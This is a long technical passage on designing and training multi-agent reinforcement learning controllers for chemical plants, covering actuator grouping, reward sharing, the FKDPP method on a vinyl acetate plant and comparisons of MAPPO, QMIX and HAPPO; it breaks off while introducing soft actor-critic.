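$$T_1 = T_0 + \frac{1}{F}\left(q_1 + \frac{R}{F+R}\,q_3\right), \qquad T_3 = T_0 + \frac{1}{F}\left(q_1 + q_3\right)$$

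and the formula above gives

$$\lambda_{11} = 1 + \frac{R}{F}$$

Without a recycle, the entry is 1. When the recycle flow is twice the feed, the entry is 3, so the reactor's heater loses two-thirds of its effect on the reactor once another controller holds the separator's temperature. According to the textbook, entries of about 5 to 10 or more mark a plant that is fundamentally difficult to control, and this plant reaches 5 when the recycle flow is four times the feed. The heat of reaction would change these numbers, so an engineer should take the gains from the full simulator.

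The relative gain array measures only two-way interaction, so one unit can still disturb another when an entry is 1. Without the recycle, for example, the entry would be 1 because the separator could not disturb the reactor, but the reactor would still disturb the separator.

Bristol's array was designed for single loops, but it also suggests which actuators belong under one agent. If no pairing of two actuators has entries near 1, the simplest remedy is to give both to the same agent. Hofmann, Groell and Hagenmeyer found a workable set of single loops for a falling film evaporator, but expected a joint controller to do better because two of the loops interacted strongly.

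A joint agent does not remove the difficulty of controlling a plant whose relative gain array has very large entries. The textbook's distillation column has an entry of 35.1, and a controller that cancels such interactions by inverting the plant model is very sensitive to small errors in how the actuators respond. An agent trained on one exact simulator could easily learn a similarly sensitive policy, so its training should vary the actuators' gains.

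Units that can replace one another, such as the two reactors, should share an agent. *Apparatus, Method, Program, and Recording Medium* (Matsubara, Cui and colleagues, 2021), a patent held by the control-system maker Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, suggests the same for devices that have to move together. It also recommends assigning no device to more than one agent, to avoid learning the same thing twice. For the example plant, these rules put $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ under one agent and $Q_3$ under another.

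### What each agent reads

Each extra measurement gives an agent more to learn and adds a signal that can fail, but with too few measurements the agent can't tell why its unit is changing. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multiagent Networked Systems* (Qu, Wierman and Li, 2022) gives conditions under which an agent in a network can safely ignore distant units.

In their model, each unit's next state depends only on its own state and action and on the states of adjacent units. (The results extend to dependence on the neighbours' actions as well.) Each agent acts on local information and each unit earns its own bounded reward. Let $Q_i$ be the total discounted reward that unit $i$ can expect from now on. Now change the states and actions of every unit more than $\kappa$ links away from unit $i$, and leave the nearer ones alone. Qu and colleagues call the influence exponentially decaying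 if this changes $Q_i$ by at most

$$c\,\rho^{\kappa+1}, \qquad \rho < 1$$

They prove that this decay always holds with $\rho$ equal to the discount factor $\gamma$. A disturbance crosses one link per time step, so one that starts beyond $\kappa$ links needs $\kappa+1$ steps to reach unit $i$, and by then discounting has reduced its weight to $\gamma^{\kappa+1}$. The decay is faster, with $\rho = \gamma\mu$, if the effect of each unit's starting condition fades at a rate $\mu < 1$ per step whatever policies the agents follow.

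This allows each agent to learn from its neighbourhood instead of the whole plant. The resulting policies come close to a point where small changes no longer improve them, though a better joint policy may exist. Faizal, Ozdaglar and Wainwright show in *Local Policies for Graph-Structured Markov Decision Processes* that agents that read only the units within $m$ links can come exponentially close to the global optimum as $m$ grows. Their result requires, roughly, that a disturbance shrink as it passes from unit to unit.

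The recycle stream weakens these results because it shortens the distances between units. Links in a plant follow the flow, so in a line of ten units, nothing that happens in the tenth can reach the first. A recycle from the tenth to the first puts them one link apart. In the three-unit example, every unit is within two links of every other, so a two-link neighbourhood covers the whole plant.

The guaranteed rate is also too slow to help. With Yao and colleagues' discount factor of 0.95, a separator agent that reads only its own unit and the second reactor could misjudge its future reward by up to $0.95^2$, or 90%, of the largest possible total. Reducing that bound to 1% would take about 90 links. The bound tightens a little if deviations in the plant die out over time. A vessel with a ten-minute time constant keeps about 97% of a deviation after each 18-second step, which gives $\rho \approx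 0.92$ and still requires nearly 60 links. Longer steps would reduce the discount factor, but a disturbance could then cross several units in one step. Some reactors can settle at either of two temperatures with the same heat input, so the effect of their starting condition may never die out.

These are worst-case bounds, and the real influence may be much smaller. Influence dies out mainly because tanks average out disturbances and controllers correct them. In the simplified heat balance with a recycle of twice the feed, two-thirds of any change in the separator's temperature reaches the reactor if nothing there responds. If the controller holds the reactor's temperature steady, almost none of the change travels further. Agents that are still learning do not hold temperatures well, so influence spreads furthest early in training.

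The engineer can measure the decay in the simulator instead of assuming it, by stepping one actuator at a time with the other controllers running and recording how far each measurement moves. Matsubara and colleagues describe a related filter, which drops a sensor from an agent's inputs if its readings have little correlation with the agent's device. In their example, two pairs of valves sit on separate pipe branches, and an agent on one branch does not need the upstream flow readings from the other. Historical plant data can cause such a filter to drop a useful sensor, because a temperature that an existing loop controls well hardly moves and so shows little correlation with any device.

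In the example, the separator affects the first reactor only through the recycle stream, so the reactors' agent should read that stream's temperature, flow and composition where it enters that reactor. Those readings capture the separator's whole effect on the next step, but they don't show what the separator's agent will do afterwards.

### What each agent is rewarded for

A *local* reward gives each agent only the reward from its own unit, while a *shared* reward gives every agent the plant's total. A *mixed* reward is the agent's own local reward plus a weight $w$ times the other agents' local rewards.

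Suppose extra heat improves the separator's reward by 0.10 per step, while the hotter recycle lowers the reactors' reward by 0.20. With a local reward, the separator's agent learns to add the heat. With a shared reward, it learns not to, because the plant's reward falls by 0.10. With a mixed reward, its gain is $0.10 - 0.20w$, so it stops adding heat only if $w$ is above 0.5. The right weight depends on how strongly the units affect each other, which the engineer may not know in advance.

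A shared reward avoids this problem but makes credit assignment harder. The patent uses a shared reward, with an example formula for a manufacturing plant:

$$r = 100 \times \text{yield} - 50 \times \text{impurity ratio} - 10{,}000 \times \text{number of alarms}$$

If yield is a fraction, one alarm cancels the reward for 100 steps of perfect yield. Every agent receives that penalty, including those that did not contribute to the alarm.

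Mixing rewards by distance avoids having to guess a weight. In Qu and colleagues' method, each agent learns from the estimated future rewards of the units within $\kappa$ links and ignores the rest. Setting $\kappa = 0$ gives a purely local reward, and a large enough $\kappa$ covers the whole plant. The effects of an agent's actions travel with the flow, so in a plant the relevant units are those downstream, including any that a recycle feeds.

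The clearest recent warning about local training comes from supply chains. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) uses the Beer Game, a classic teaching simulation in which a retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory each decide every week how much to order. Goods typically take two weeks to arrive, only the retailer sees customer demand, and the players pay for surplus stock and unfilled orders. The researchers used copies of a small language model, Qwen-3 4B, as the players and trained them with reinforcement learning.

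Without training, the four agents had an average cost of 1,585 over 30 games, and the worst game cost 2,847. Training one model on the pooled experience of all four roles cut the average to 952 and the worst case to 1,353, with each role still acting on its own information during the game. Training a separate model for each role on that role's own costs led to a higher average cost than no training, and very large orders persisted.

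The failed version used both local costs and separate models, so its failure doesn't show that local rewards were to blame. Local costs worked well when the agents shared a model. Of the four reward schemes that Long and colleagues compared for the pooled model, the best judged each order by the ordering agent's own costs from that week onwards. Pooling probably helped by giving the model four times the experience and making the four players behave consistently. The study is good evidence against training agents in isolation, but it doesn't show that a shared reward is necessary.

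Some findings from the Beer Game carry over to plants, because the game also has units in series, delays between them, and influence in both directions, as goods move down the chain and orders move up. Long and colleagues found that small differences in decisions grew along the chain and over time, even when customer demand was constant. A plant with a recycle stream could plausibly amplify its agents' errors in the same way.

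Other features do not carry over to a plant. The four players do nearly the same job, so one model can serve them all, whereas a reactor and a separator need different policies. The agents were language models placing weekly orders, a task far from continuous control. A plant usually has one owner, who can calculate a plant-wide reward, while separate firms in a supply chain may refuse to share their costs. A sensible starting point for the example is therefore a shared economic reward plus a penalty on each agent for breaking its own unit's limits. If learning is too slow, the engineer can restrict each agent's reward to the units it affects.

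### Whether agents exchange information

Agents can share measurements, actions or learned messages. Measurements are usually easy to share because the plant's control system already collects them. Sharing actions gives earlier warning. If the separator's agent raises $Q_3$, the separator takes minutes to heat up, so an agent on the reactors that reads the new $Q_3$ can reduce its own heat before the hotter recycle arrives.

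Two agents cannot both wait for each other's current action before acting. They must either act in a fixed order, as Franzoso and colleagues' engine and turbine agents did, or use each other's actions from the previous step. The patent allows the second arrangement by treating other devices' current or recent settings as ordinary inputs.

In *message passing*, an agent's network produces a short list of numbers that other agents take as additional inputs, and training determines what the numbers mean. These messages can compress many measurements or convey something that no single instrument shows. But operators can't read them, and an agent that relies on them may behave badly when they stop. In a plant with a working data network, it makes sense to share measurements and actions first and add learned messages only if they clearly improve the result. Whatever the agents share, some training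 episodes should include a loss of communication, particularly if the plant uses several agents so that control doesn't depend on the network.

### Two designs for a vinyl acetate plant

Researchers have tested several of these choices on a simulated plant that makes vinyl acetate monomer, a chemical used in paints and adhesives. Ethylene, oxygen and acetic acid react to form vinyl acetate and water. The plant then separates the product and recycles unreacted ethylene and acetic acid. *Controlling the Production Load of a Vinyl Acetate Monomer Plant*, by Hashimoto, Onishi and colleagues, uses a version with 26 PID controllers and 109 sensors. An agent that could raise, lower or hold each of the 26 set-points would have $3^{26}$, or about 2.5 trillion, joint actions.

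*Factorial kernel dynamic policy programming* (FKDPP) deals with this number by dividing the actions and keeping the observations broad. Matsubara and colleagues describe the procedure in the patent:

1. Give each agent one device, or a few, and a set of permitted settings.
2. Each agent applies a setting to its device. At the start, an operator can choose these settings.
3. Each agent reads the plant's sensors. All of them may read every sensor, and their inputs may include the other agents' settings.
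4. One formula turns the plant's condition into a reward for everyone.
5. Each agent updates its own policy from the readings, its own setting and the reward, independently of the other agents.
6. Each agent recommends its next setting, and the cycle repeats from step 2. The interval depends on the plant's time constant and might be 30 seconds.

The learning in step 5 is kernel dynamic policy programming. In its standard form, agent $i$ keeps a number $\Psi_i(s, a_i)$, its preference for setting $a_i$ when the plant is in state $s$, and chooses settings with probability

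$$\pi_i(a_i \mid s) = \frac{e^{\eta \Psi_i(s, a_i)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\eta \Psi_i(s, a')}}$$

After each step, which leads to state $s'$ with reward $r$, the preference for the chosen setting changes by

$$r + \gamma\,\bar{\Psi}_i(s') - \bar{\Psi}_i(s)$$

where $\bar{\Psi}_i(s)$ is the average preference in state $s$, weighted by the current probabilities. A setting that did better than expected gains preference, and one that did worse loses it.

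The formulas come from maximising reward minus a penalty for moving the policy away from its previous version. The constant $\eta$ controls how cautious the updates are. Suppose a valve has three equally preferred settings, each with a probability of 33%, and the preference for one of them rises by 1. That setting's probability rises to 58% with $\eta = 1$, but only to 36% with $\eta = 0.1$. Small updates keep an agent with little data from overreacting to a lucky result. They also make the plant appear to change more slowly to the other agents.

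The "kernel" part handles the many sensors. An agent can't store a preference for every possible state, so it estimates the preference in a new state from similar states it has visited.

The "factorial" part is the division of the policy over the actuators:

$$\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid s) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} \pi_i(a_i \mid s)$$

Each agent learns preferences only for its own settings. For 26 set-points with three choices each, the team needs 78 preferences per state instead of 2.5 trillion. But the agents choose independently given the same readings, so the team can't learn a rule such as "raise one of these two, but not both" unless the agents can tell from the readings which one to raise. Letting an agent read the others' last settings helps. Matsubara and colleagues argue in their patent that the shared readings make the agents cooperate indirectly, because each one sees the results of the others'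 actions, but they give no measurements to support this.

The experimental support comes from the simulator. *Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming for Vinyl Acetate Monomer Plant Model Control* (2018) introduced FKDPP on this benchmark. In *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2020) replaced the kernel with an approximation that needs less computation. Without any knowledge of the plant model, their method learned a stable policy that increased production and performed comparably to state-of-the-art model-based control. A plant that already has good model-based control would therefore gain little from it. The method also has parameters that need careful tuning, a burden that Zhu, Takami and colleagues (2022) tried to reduce in *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale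 process control*. FKDPP itself later controlled part of a real chemical plant for 35 consecutive days, according to Yokogawa (2022).

*Local Control is All You Need* (Bougie et al., 2022) divides the observations as well as the actions. Its global policy is a collection of local policies, each of which controls one region of the plant and reads only that region's measurements. Each policy has a much smaller problem to learn but can't detect a disturbance coming from another region, so the policies share their actions and pass messages. The paper reports significantly higher average scores than the baselines, from fewer samples, on robotic tasks and the vinyl acetate plant.

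The two designs suit different plants. FKDPP needs no learned messages, but every agent must have access to plant-wide data. Local policies suit a plant with many sensors and clear boundaries between its sections, but recycle streams cross those boundaries, so the policies depend on the links between them.

### Valves or set-points

In *hierarchical control*, an agent adjusts the set-points at which PID loops hold the plant, instead of moving valves itself. The loops still handle fast disturbances.

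Keeping the inner loops can remove interactions between agents. In the pressurised vessel, the gas valve affects the liquid level because it changes the pressure that pushes liquid out. *Multivariable Feedback Control* recommends adding a controller that holds the liquid flow at a set-point. The gas flow then no longer affects the level, so the interaction runs only one way and the natural pairing is clearly best. Two agents that set flows would therefore have an easier problem than two that set valve positions.

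The agent can also act less often. Hashimoto and colleagues trained a single agent to move production on the vinyl acetate plant to a target level, making one decision every 30 minutes. A 30-hour episode takes 60 decisions, compared with 6,000 at the 18-second interval in the two-reactor benchmark. Longer intervals between decisions also help an agent account for delayed effects. With a discount factor of 0.95, an effect half an hour away has a weight of 95% at 30-minute steps, compared with 0.6% at 18-second steps.

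Hashimoto and colleagues followed the plant's control guide and let the agent control two of the 26 set-points: the pressure of a steam drum and the oxygen feed's quality controller. They left out the rest because many were irrelevant to the task and large action spaces generally made learning less stable. When they added simulated rain, which cools the heaters, they also let the agent control the steam flow to a reboiler. The agent learned to raise the steam flow when rain began, as the simulator's manual recommends. Learning was stable with rain, but without it the agent's score rose early and then fell sharply, probably because every episode began from the same condition and the agent saw too little variety.

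An earlier study, *Synthesizing Chemical Plant Operation Procedures* (2019), went further in this direction, with an agent that read seven sensors and adjusted one set-point to recover from a change in ethylene feed pressure. Both experiments used a single agent, so the size of the vinyl acetate plant does not by itself require several agents. However, they covered particular operations rather than the running of the whole plant.

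Hierarchical control responds more slowly, and the agent also learns how the loops below it behave with their present tuning. If an engineer retunes those loops later, the agent will be controlling a plant that behaves differently from the one it learned on. Having agents move valves directly makes sense when the PID loop itself is the problem, as on ENEOS Materials' distillation column. Those agents have to act quickly, and no loop softens a bad action before it reaches the process.

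Set-points are the better choice for the two-reactor plant. Each vessel would have a PID controller that adjusts its heat input to hold a temperature. Every few minutes, the reactors' agent would set two temperatures and the separator's agent would set one. If the link between the control rooms failed, the PID controllers would keep holding the last temperatures they received.

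## Training the controllers together

The two-reactor plant now has two agents. One sets the temperature targets of both reactors, and the other sets the separator's. Both start with random policies in the same simulator, and the recycle stream carries the effects of each agent's mistakes to the other. Engineers organise the training in three main ways. In *independent learning*, each agent trains alone and treats the others as part of the plant. In *centralised training with decentralised execution*, the agents share information during training, then act on their own readings afterwards. In *sequential training*, one agent learns at a time while the others keep their policies fixed.

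| Scheme | What each agent needs during training | What changes, and when | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent learning | Its own readings and actions, and the reward | All the agents' networks, after each batch of experience | One policy per agent |
| Centralised training, decentralised execution | The same, plus a learning signal from a shared network that reads the whole plant | The shared network and all the policies, after each batch | One policy per agent; the shared network has no further use |
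| Sequential training | Its own readings and actions, and the reward, while the other policies stand still | One agent's policy at a time | One policy per agent |

### Why the plant seems to change

Take one agent, $i$, and let $a_{-i}$ stand for the actions of all the others. The simulator's rule $T(s, \mathbf{a}, s')$ gives the probability of the next state $s'$ once every action is known. Agent $i$ controls only its own action, so the probability that it experiences is an average over what the others might do:

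$$P_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \Big[\prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j(a_j \mid s)\Big]\, T\big(s, (a_i, a_{-i}), s'\big)$$

$T$ comes from the physics and stays the same, but the policies $\pi_j$ do not. When the others update to new policies $\pi'_j$, the agent's transition probabilities shift by

$$P'_i - P_i = \sum_{a_{-i}} \Big[\prod_{j \neq i} \pi'_j(a_j \mid s) - \prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j(a_j \mid s)\Big]\, T\big(s, (a_i, a_{-i}), s'\big)$$

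Suppose the separator's agent keeps its target unchanged. The separator overheats with probability 0.9 if the reactors' agent raises its temperatures, and 0.1 if it does not. Early in training the reactors' agent raises them 20% of the time, so the separator overheats with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. After some updates it raises them 70% of the time, and the probability becomes 0.66. This change in the likely outcome of the same action in the same state is called non-stationarity.

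When the other agents change their policies, the next-state probabilities each agent faces shift too. Summed over all possible next states, this shift is at most the total change in the other agents' action probabilities, so the plant changes slowly for each agent when the others update in small steps. Even so, De La Fuente, Noguer i Alonso and Casadellà (2024) point out in *Game Theory and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that old experience becomes less relevant as policies change, so each agent needs more experience.

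Non-stationarity removes two guarantees that hold for a single agent. One belongs to Q-learning, which keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total discounted reward that follows action $a$ in state $s$ and corrects it after every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\Big]$$

If one agent sees the full state, keeps trying every action in every state and shrinks the step size $\alpha$ at a suitable rate, these estimates converge to the correct values. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2019) explains that the proof also requires the outcomes of each state and action to follow the same probability distribution every time. Other agents break this condition by changing their behavior as they learn.

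The other guarantee is for *trust region* methods, which limit how far a policy can move in one update. For a single agent, the exact version of such a method never makes the policy worse. When several agents update at once, the team can get worse even if each agent's update would have been an improvement by itself. Both guarantees assume exact calculations, so even a single neural network trained in a plant simulator would meet their conditions only approximately.

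### Independent learning

In independent learning, the simulator runs for a batch of steps while each agent records its own readings, actions and rewards. Each agent then updates from its own record. Amato notes that any single-agent algorithm works, and that independent learning is the only option when no central training phase is possible. FKDPP, the method from the vinyl acetate plant, is similar because its agents also update separately.

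*Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhong, Kuba and colleagues, 2023) gives a small game that shows how simultaneous updates go wrong. The game fits the example plant if each reactor has its own agent that either adds heat or does not. The team's reward is 0 if neither agent adds heat, 2 if exactly one does, and −1 if both do.

Suppose each agent adds heat 30% of the time, which earns 0.75 on average. With this partner, always adding heat earns 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1, and never adding it earns 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. Both agents therefore switch to always adding heat, and the reward falls to −1, the worst possible. If they then respond to each other again, both stop heating and earn 0. They can alternate between these two outcomes forever without reaching the reward of 2.

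### A shared critic

An *actor-critic* method trains two kinds of network. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the total discounted reward to expect from the present state. Because only training uses the critic, it can read information that the agents will not have in service. Multi-agent PPO (MAPPO), which Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, tested widely, applies this idea to proximal policy optimisation. One round of training has four steps:

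1. All the agents act in the simulator with their current policies for a batch of steps.
2. The critic $V$ reads the plant's state $s_t$ before and after each step. The difference between what happened and what it expected is $\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$. A weighted sum of this and later differences gives the *advantage* $\hat{A}_t$, an estimate of how much better the joint action was than usual.
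3. Each agent adjusts its own policy to increase

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_{i}\,\hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i},\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_{i} = \frac{\pi_i^{\text{new}}(a_{i,t} \mid o_{i,t})}{\pi_i^{\text{old}}(a_{i,t} \mid o_{i,t})}$$

4. The critic adjusts its own network to reduce $\big(V(s_t) - \hat{R}_t\big)^2$, where $\hat{R}_t$ is the discounted reward that actually followed. The next round starts with fresh experience.

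Here $o_{i,t}$ is agent $i$'s observation at time $t$. The clipping in step 3 limits the size of each update. For example, if an action had probability 0.30 and turned out well, then with $\epsilon = 0.2$, raising its probability to 0.36 improves the objective, but raising it further has no additional benefit.

The shared critic partly solves the credit assignment problem by separating the effect of the actions from that of the plant's condition. If a cold feed is about to lower the reward for 20 steps, a critic that receives the feed temperature already predicts a low score. A critic that received only the separator's instrument readings would attribute the loss to whatever the separator's agent had just done. Some shared critics also take every agent's action as input. Given all the actions, the next state follows $T$, which does not change during training.

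MAPPO does not separate one agent's contribution from another's. Suppose the reactors' agent makes a move that lowers the shared return by 1.5, and the separator's agent makes one that raises it by 0.5. Both agents receive an advantage of −1, so training makes both actions less likely. The error averages out only over many steps of experience, as the separator's good move also occurs alongside better moves by the reactors' agent.

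COMA, a method from 2018, evaluates each agent separately by taking the value of the joint action and subtracting the value expected when only that agent's action varies. Schmidt, Brosig and colleagues note in *An Introduction to Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that this leaves out correlations between agents and becomes inefficient in complex settings.

The critic's inputs also affect training. *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zawalski et al., 2021) compared a critic that received all the agents' observations with one that received the simulator's full state. The full state contained more information, but on two of the harder tasks the agents trained with it learned much more slowly and often failed. An engineer could therefore start with the agents' combined observations and add hidden simulator variables only if they help.

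### Splitting the team's value

*Value factorisation* extends Q-learning to a team. Each agent learns a value $Q_i$ for each of its own actions, and training combines these into a value for the joint action, $Q_{\text{tot}}$. The simplest version, VDN, adds them up. *QMIX* (2018) introduced a more flexible combination,

$$Q_{\text{tot}}(s, \mathbf{a}) = f_s(Q_1, \dots, Q_n), \qquad \frac{\partial f_s}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0$$

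where a *mixing network* computes $f_s$. The condition on the right means that $Q_{\text{tot}}$ never falls when one agent's value rises. Each agent can then choose the action with its own highest value, and together these choices maximise $Q_{\text{tot}}$. Neither training nor service then requires a search through the joint actions.

Training reduces the squared error, which *Weighted QMIX* (2020) gives as

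$$\big(Q_{\text{tot}}(s, \mathbf{a}) - y\big)^2, \qquad y = r + \gamma \max_{\mathbf{a}'} Q^-_{\text{tot}}(s', \mathbf{a}')$$

where $Q^-_{\text{tot}}$ comes from an older copy of the networks, which keeps the target steady for a while. The correction to agent $i$'s value is proportional to

$$\big(Q_{\text{tot}} - y\big)\,\frac{\partial f_s}{\partial Q_i}$$

so the mixing network divides a single team error among the agents. If the slope is 1.5 for the separator and 0.2 for the reactors, the separator's value receives most of the correction. The slopes depend on the state, so the shares can change with the plant's condition. After training, the engineer keeps the agents' value networks and discards the mixing network.

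*Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adds that the mixing network needs only each agent's value and returns only a correction, so training can work over a limited communication link.

The condition on $f_s$ fails when one agent's best action depends on what another does. In the heating game, heating one reactor raises the payoff if the other's heater is off and lowers it if the other's is on, so no combination of this kind can represent the payoffs. If VDN fits its sum to the four payoffs with equal weight, it assigns 1.25 to leaving both heaters off, 0.75 to heating one reactor and 0.25 to heating both. It would therefore leave both off and get a payoff of 0 instead of 2. Bhustali and colleagues found the same weakness in systems with spare components.

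Value factorisation therefore suits units that contribute separately to the plant's reward and choose among a few settings. The example plant has continuous temperature targets and units that affect each other strongly, so a shared critic fits it better.

### Training one agent at a time

If the other policies stay fixed, the average in $P_i$ stops changing and the agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem. An engineer can therefore train the agents one at a time. The separator's agent trains first, while PID controllers hold the reactors at fixed temperatures. The engineer then freezes its policy and trains the reactors' agent against it, and can repeat the cycle until neither agent improves. The sorting and pressing agents on the recycling line trained this way for a single cycle.

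Yongacoglu and colleagues describe a version for agents that have no coordinator. For a long phase, all the agents run Q-learning while keeping their policies fixed, apart from occasional random actions. They then update together, but each agent has some chance of keeping its old policy, which stops the endless switching of the heating game.

Such methods settle at a *Nash equilibrium*, a joint policy that no agent can improve by changing alone. This equilibrium can be poor. For example, the agents might settle at a cool operating point where raising either unit's temperature alone lowers the reward, although raising both would increase it. In a two-agent example from Yongacoglu and colleagues, the agents receive a reward of $-a$ per step at the poor equilibrium and $a$ at the best one. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the difference in total discounted reward is $2a/(1-\gamma)$, or $40a$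 when $\gamma = 0.95$.

In the improved algorithm, each agent compares its latest score with its best recent one and tries random policies more often when the latest is lower. The agents then provably spend nearly all their time at the best joint policy, if the problem is finite and every agent sees the full state. The proof also relies on the agents finding that policy by chance, which would take far too long with neural networks on a plant.

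### Updates that cannot make the team worse

Training each agent to completion needs a separate set of simulations for every agent. Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to update agents in turn on the same batch of experience. It rests on an identity that holds for any team with a shared reward:

$$A(s, \mathbf{a}) = \sum_{m=1}^{n} A^m\big(s, a_{1:m-1}, a_m\big)$$

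The left side is the advantage of the joint action. Each term on the right is the extra value that agent $m$'s action adds once the actions of agents 1 to $m-1$ are known.

In the heating game, for example, the current policies earn an expected reward of 0.75. If the first agent adds heat in its reactor, the expected reward rises to 1.1, an advantage of 0.35. Given that choice, the second agent can raise the reward to 2 by leaving its own heat off, an advantage of 0.9. The two advantages add up to 1.25, the whole gain from 0.75 to 2. Adding heat in the second reactor as well would have an advantage of −2.1, so the second agent avoids it.

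Kuba and colleagues turn this into a lower limit on the new joint policy's return, $J(\bar{\pi})$:

$$J(\bar{\pi}) \ge J(\pi) + \sum_{m=1}^{n}\Big[L^m(\bar{\pi}) - C\,D^{\max}_{\text{KL}}(\pi_m, \bar{\pi}_m)\Big], \qquad C = \frac{4\gamma\,\max|A|}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

$L^m$ is the expected advantage of agent $m$'s new policy, given the new policies of the agents before it. $D^{\max}_{\text{KL}}$ measures the largest change in agent $m$'s policy across all states. An agent can always make its bracket zero by keeping its old policy, so if each agent in turn maximises its own bracket, no bracket is negative and the team's return cannot fall. If every update order also has some chance of occurring, the policies approach Nash equilibria.

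The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- All the agents share one reward.
- Every agent reads the full state. Zhong and colleagues assume this to keep the proofs tractable, although their experiments include agents with partial views.
- Every policy gives each action at least a small probability.
- The algorithm knows the exact advantage of every joint action in every state.
- Each update applies the full penalty $C$. With $\gamma = 0.95$, $C$ is 1,520 times the largest advantage, so the guaranteed steps are tiny.

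The practical algorithms relax the last two assumptions. HATRPO replaces the penalty with a limit on how far each policy moves on average. HAPPO uses PPO's clipping instead, and updates as follows:

1. Run the simulator with the current policies and use one shared critic to estimate the advantage $\hat{A}$ at each step.
2. Put the agents in a random order.
3. Update the first agent with the ordinary PPO objective.
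4. For each later agent, replace $\hat{A}$ with

$$M = \hat{A}\,\prod_{j<m} \frac{\pi_j^{\text{new}}(a_j \mid s)}{\pi_j^{\text{old}}(a_j \mid s)}$$

and update that agent. Steps in which the earlier agents took actions that they now favour count for more.

5. Discard the batch and start again.

HAPPO combines a shared critic with sequential updates. Its return can fall in practice because it estimates the advantage from samples and only approximates the penalty. Even if both were exact, the guarantee would cover only the total reward, so a plant that must stay stable needs a separate stability condition, such as the one Yao and colleagues use in training.

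The product in step 4 has one factor for each earlier agent, and its noise can grow quickly. In *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates*, Le and Ta (2026) construct an example in which the product's average size under the new policies is at least $1.5^{m-1}/2$ for the $m$-th agent. This bound is about 1.1 for the third agent and about 12,600 for the twenty-sixth. When they trained 17 agents to control the joints of one simulated humanoid robot, the variance of the advantage peaked at over a million.

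Le and Ta cap the product at 1. The variance then stayed around 1, and the capped version of HAPPO did better than the original on most of the benchmarks, with at least three seeds per test. The methods hardly differed on tasks with at most three agents, so the two-reactor plant would not need the cap, but a team with one agent on each of the vinyl acetate plant's 26 set-points probably would. Le and Ta say it is still unknown whether trust region methods can reach the best joint policy when agents act independently.

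In 2021, HATRPO and HAPPO, which update agents one at a time, outperformed independent PPO and MAPPO on simulated robots whose limbs each had their own agent. Zhong and colleagues later found that the gap grew as the agents became more different. A reactor and a separator differ at least as much as two limbs do, so these results favour sequential updates for plants, although neither study tested a plant.

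### When independent learning is enough

Most of the evidence on independent learning comes from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small video game battles in which each agent controls one fighter with a limited view. Zawalski and colleagues collected median win rates for several methods, drawing on earlier studies. The table gives the win rates for four of the battles, in per cent.

| Battle | Independent Q-learning | Independent PPO | COMA | QMIX | MAPPO |
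|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 against 6 | 49 | 87 | 1 | 75 | 89 |
| 6 against 8 | 0 | 84 | 0 | 9 | 88 |
| 10 against 11 | 34 | 93 | 7 | 95 | 97 |
| 27 against 30 | 0 | 69 | 0 | 39 | 94 |

Independent PPO uses the same update as MAPPO, but its critic receives only the agent's own observations. It performed nearly as well as MAPPO except in the largest battle. Independent Q-learning did far worse, so the learning algorithm mattered more than the shared critic. PPO's small updates limit non-stationarity, which may explain the difference. COMA assigns credit to each agent separately, but this did not help it here.

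Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own. With two players, independent PPO averaged 24.00 points and MAPPO averaged 23.89. With five, independent PPO averaged 20.75 and MAPPO averaged 23.04. In their football tests, each agent's observations already described the whole game, so the two methods were identical.

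These results suggest that independent PPO can match a shared critic when there are few agents, or when each agent's readings cover most of what affects its reward. But they probably overstate how well independent learning would work on a plant. In most of Yu and colleagues' tests, the "independent" agents were interchangeable and shared one network, so each learned from all the agents' experience. In the one task with dissimilar agents and separate networks, independent PPO did slightly worse than MAPPO.

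The example plant's agents cannot share a network in this way. Even similar agents can perform worse with a shared network when they need to act differently. In a game from Kuba and colleagues, half the agents must choose one action and half the other, and four agents with a shared policy can earn at most an eighth of the best reward.

For the two-reactor plant, a shared critic is a sensible default because the simulator already holds the plant's full state and the critic doesn't need to be installed on the plant. If both agents read all nine measurements and receive the same reward, independent PPO should perform nearly as well, and an engineer could use it as an easy check on whether the shared critic is helping.

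### SAC and PPO on a factory with its own power supply

The choice of algorithm also matters when every agent trains with a shared critic. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sustainable Manufacturing with Integrated Microgrid* (Ballouch, Souissi and Raiss El-Fenni, 2026) compares PPO with soft actor-critic (SAC) on a simulated factory, where five agents control two production machines, a wind turbine, a 600 kWh battery and a backup generator. Each episode covers one day in one-minute steps, and the agents' readings contain random noise. The reward weights production at 0.5, energy at 0.3 and coordination at 0.2.

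SAC adds a bonus for randomness to the reward:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r_t + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\right]$$

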